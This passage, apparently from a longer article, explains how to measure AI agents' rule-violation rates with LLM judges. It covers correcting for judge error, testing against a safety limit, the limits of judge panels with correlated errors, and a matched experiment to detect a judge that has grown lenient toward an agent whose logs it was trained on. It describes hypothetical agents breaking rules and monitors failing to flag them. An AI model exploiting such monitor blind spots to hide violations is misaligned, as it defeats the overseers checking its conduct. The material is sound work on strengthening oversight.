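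The shop also can't treat the labeled runs as a random sample if it used earlier results to choose them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't influence which items are labeled. It develops a ranking method for cases where they do.

### Testing against a safety limit

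Sometimes a company only needs to know whether an agent's violation rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that limit into a limit on the judge's flag rate, which they then lower to allow for uncertainty about the judge. If the shop's limit is 15%, the judge should flag 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 17% of B's runs when B is exactly at the limit. With 700 labelled runs and 10,000 judged runs, B passes only if the judge flags fewer than 15.3% of the judged runs.

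Using B's threshold for A would be unsafe. If A broke rules in 16% of its runs, which is over the limit, the judge would flag only 14.6% of A's runs, and the shop would approve A.

### When do several judges help?

An unrelated judge is a useful check because it probably doesn't favour the same agent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used agents and judges from a single model family, and acknowledges that its results can't separate general problems with judges from problems with that family. It describes repeating its main test with another family as the most valuable next step. But a model also labelled 39 of the paper's 54 reference cases, so changing the judge alone wouldn't make the test fully independent.

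Combining the judges' verdicts can reduce the effect of contamination. Suppose the shop adds two unrelated judges that each catch 85% of both agents' violations, and takes a majority vote. If the three judges' errors are independent, the panel catches 89% of A's violations and 94% of B's, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. But if all three treat a courier's notice as proof of delivery, they will miss the same violations, and voting won't correct those errors.

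In practice, judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1) φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6.

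The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, where judges can share an "error" by siding with a large minority. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a separate test with pairs of chatbot answers. More complex ways of combining the verdicts recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

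Mikhailov and colleagues got a similar result. The best of their 12 judges had an average F1 of 49.4, compared with 48.9 for a vote among the top five and 45.7 for a vote among all 12. Adding weak judges can lower accuracy even if their errors are independent. For example, if three judges are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority vote is right only 87% of the time.

Mixing model families is therefore most useful when the judges are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, or when they favour different agents. A large panel may still draw on only a few models. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) points out that the 44 evaluators supplied with one benchmark come from a few base models with different instructions. A developer can use the labelled runs to check whether the panel beats its best member on each agent. The panel's violation rates need the same correction as a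 single judge's.

### The matched experiment

The judge may be less sensitive to A's violations because it was trained on A's logs, or because those violations are harder to spot. The corrected rates are the same either way, but a developer deciding whether to train on A's logs again needs to know the cause. The matched experiment outlined earlier can separate the two explanations. It uses two equivalent training sets, except that one replaces A's logs with runs by an unrelated agent C. Neither set should contain runs by B. The developer trains several judges on each set with different random seeds, using the same labellers, teacher model and training method, then compares the change in sensitivity between the two sets for A with the change for B.

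Replacing A's logs rather than removing them keeps the amount of data fixed. Otherwise, the judge trained without them might do worse just because it had fewer examples. Suppose the average sensitivities are as follows.

| Training data | A's violations caught | B's violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| With A's logs | 65% | 85% |
| With C's logs instead | 80% | 84% |

The effect of A's logs is then (65 − 80) − (85 − 84) = −16 points. Without A's logs, a 4-point gap between the agents remains, so A's violations are slightly harder to spot. The comparison with B is needed because C's runs might be better or worse training material in general. It would help to test on several agents besides B, and to repeat the experiment with another agent in C's place.

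The developer should compare specificity in the same way, because lower sensitivity for A is a sign of leniency only if specificity doesn't fall too. If both fall, the judge has become worse at judging A without clearly favouring it.

Several judges per training set are necessary because retraining on the same data with a different seed also changes the results. If sensitivity varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, a comparison with five judges per set can reliably detect an effect of about 6 points. Unlike labelling more test runs, training more judges averages out this variation. It also needs no extra labels, because all the judges can be tested on the same runs.

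If an effect appears, a third training set can help explain it. The developer would have another model reword A's messages in the training logs and leave the tool calls and results unchanged. If judges trained on the reworded logs no longer miss more of A's violations, the original judges had probably learned to trust A's way of writing.
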